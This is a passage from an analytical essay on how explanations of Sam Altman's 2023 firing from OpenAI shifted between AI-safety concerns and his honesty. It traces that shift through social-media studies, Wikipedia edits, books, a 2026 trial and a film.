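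People also continued to discuss the firing online. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) sorted posts from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT by 128 features, one of which was a mention of Altman. It reports that these mentions were mostly about the 2023 firing, but this too measures interest in the firing rather than belief in the safety explanation.

*How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (Stanusch and Rogers, 2026) is the most detailed study of the online reaction. Stanusch and Rogers collected posts about Altman on X and LinkedIn from 16 November 2023 until early or mid-January 2024. For LinkedIn, they mapped which hashtags appeared together and read ten posts from each major cluster. They also read the 50 LinkedIn posts with the most engagement in a network of users who mentioned one another. For X, they mapped who reposted whom.

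Stanusch and Rogers identified three dominant themes. One was longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is among our most important moral duties. They called the others "regulatory ambivalence" and "techno-hagiography", after the word for an admiring biography of a saint. The themes suggest that people used the firing to argue about the future of AI, the role of government and the greatness of technology leaders.

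According to one paper, the AI industry often deflects criticism by turning to future problems, or absorbs it by presenting itself as best placed to solve them. If this is right, the quarrel between accelerationists and doomers was convenient for the industry as a whole, because it was mostly about what AI might become rather than the harm it was already doing.

The study's method is good for finding themes but not for estimating how common a belief was. The researchers searched from new accounts registered with an interest in technology, science and business, on platforms whose users are not typical of the public. Few of the people posting could have known what the directors had discussed, so even a perfect count of their opinions would not help explain the vote.

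### After the denials

The safety explanation persisted after Shear, Toner and the outside reviewers denied it. Wikipedia's article on the firing shows how the explanation changed. In the opening paragraph of an early version, editors attributed Altman's removal to concerns about his handling of AI safety and to allegations of abusive behaviour. By 2026 they had added commercialisation and lying to the list and said the concerns came from employees led by Sutskever and Murati.

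Safety still came first in that list. The two footnotes supporting it cite the Reuters report about Q* and a TweakTown article about the same supposed breakthrough, so one of the most prominent statements that safety caused the firing rests on a letter that nobody has produced.

Journalists had begun to look at Altman's honesty as early as the week of his return, when The Washington Post suggested that his departure from Y Combinator was a clue to the board's reasons. The emphasis moved further toward honesty in May 2024, when Toner accused him of "outright lying". But Jan Leike had resigned less than two weeks before her interview came out, complaining about "shiny products", so in the same month the public got new evidence for the honesty explanation and a new reason to believe the safety one.

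Geoffrey Hinton also supported the safety explanation. In October 2024, just after winning a Nobel Prize, he said he was proud that his former student Sutskever had fired Altman. He explained that Altman had turned out to care much less about safety than about profits. Hinton knows Sutskever well, but he was not on the board and did not claim to describe its discussions.

Books published in 2025 gave both explanations more space. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, focuses on what he allegedly told different people, including about safety reviews. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* pays more attention to ideology and describes rival camps of "boomers" and "doomers" at OpenAI, but it also recounts Sutskever's and Murati's complaints about Altman's behavior. The OpenAI Files, an online archive released by two watchdog groups in June 2025, combines doubts about Altman's integrity with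 concerns about safety and the company's restructuring.

By the 2026 trial, news coverage usually focused on Altman's honesty. Reporters led with Sutskever's accusation that Altman had shown a "pattern of lying" and with Murati's distrust of what Altman told her, partly because Musk's lawyers were attacking Altman's credibility. TechCrunch still used the trial to examine OpenAI's safety record.

Marcus combined honesty and safety that year in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*. He asks readers whether they would want Altman alone to decide on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. His argument is much closer to treating safety as the reason Altman's honesty matters than to the story of a conflict between doomers and accelerationists.

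The firing is also the subject of a film, *Artificial* (2026), with Andrew Garfield as Altman and Yura Borisov as Sutskever. Screenwriters have to invent private conversations, and a dispute over whether AI endangers humanity is easier to dramatise than a year of screenshots about management. The film is not evidence of the directors' motives, but it may well shape what many people believe those motives were.
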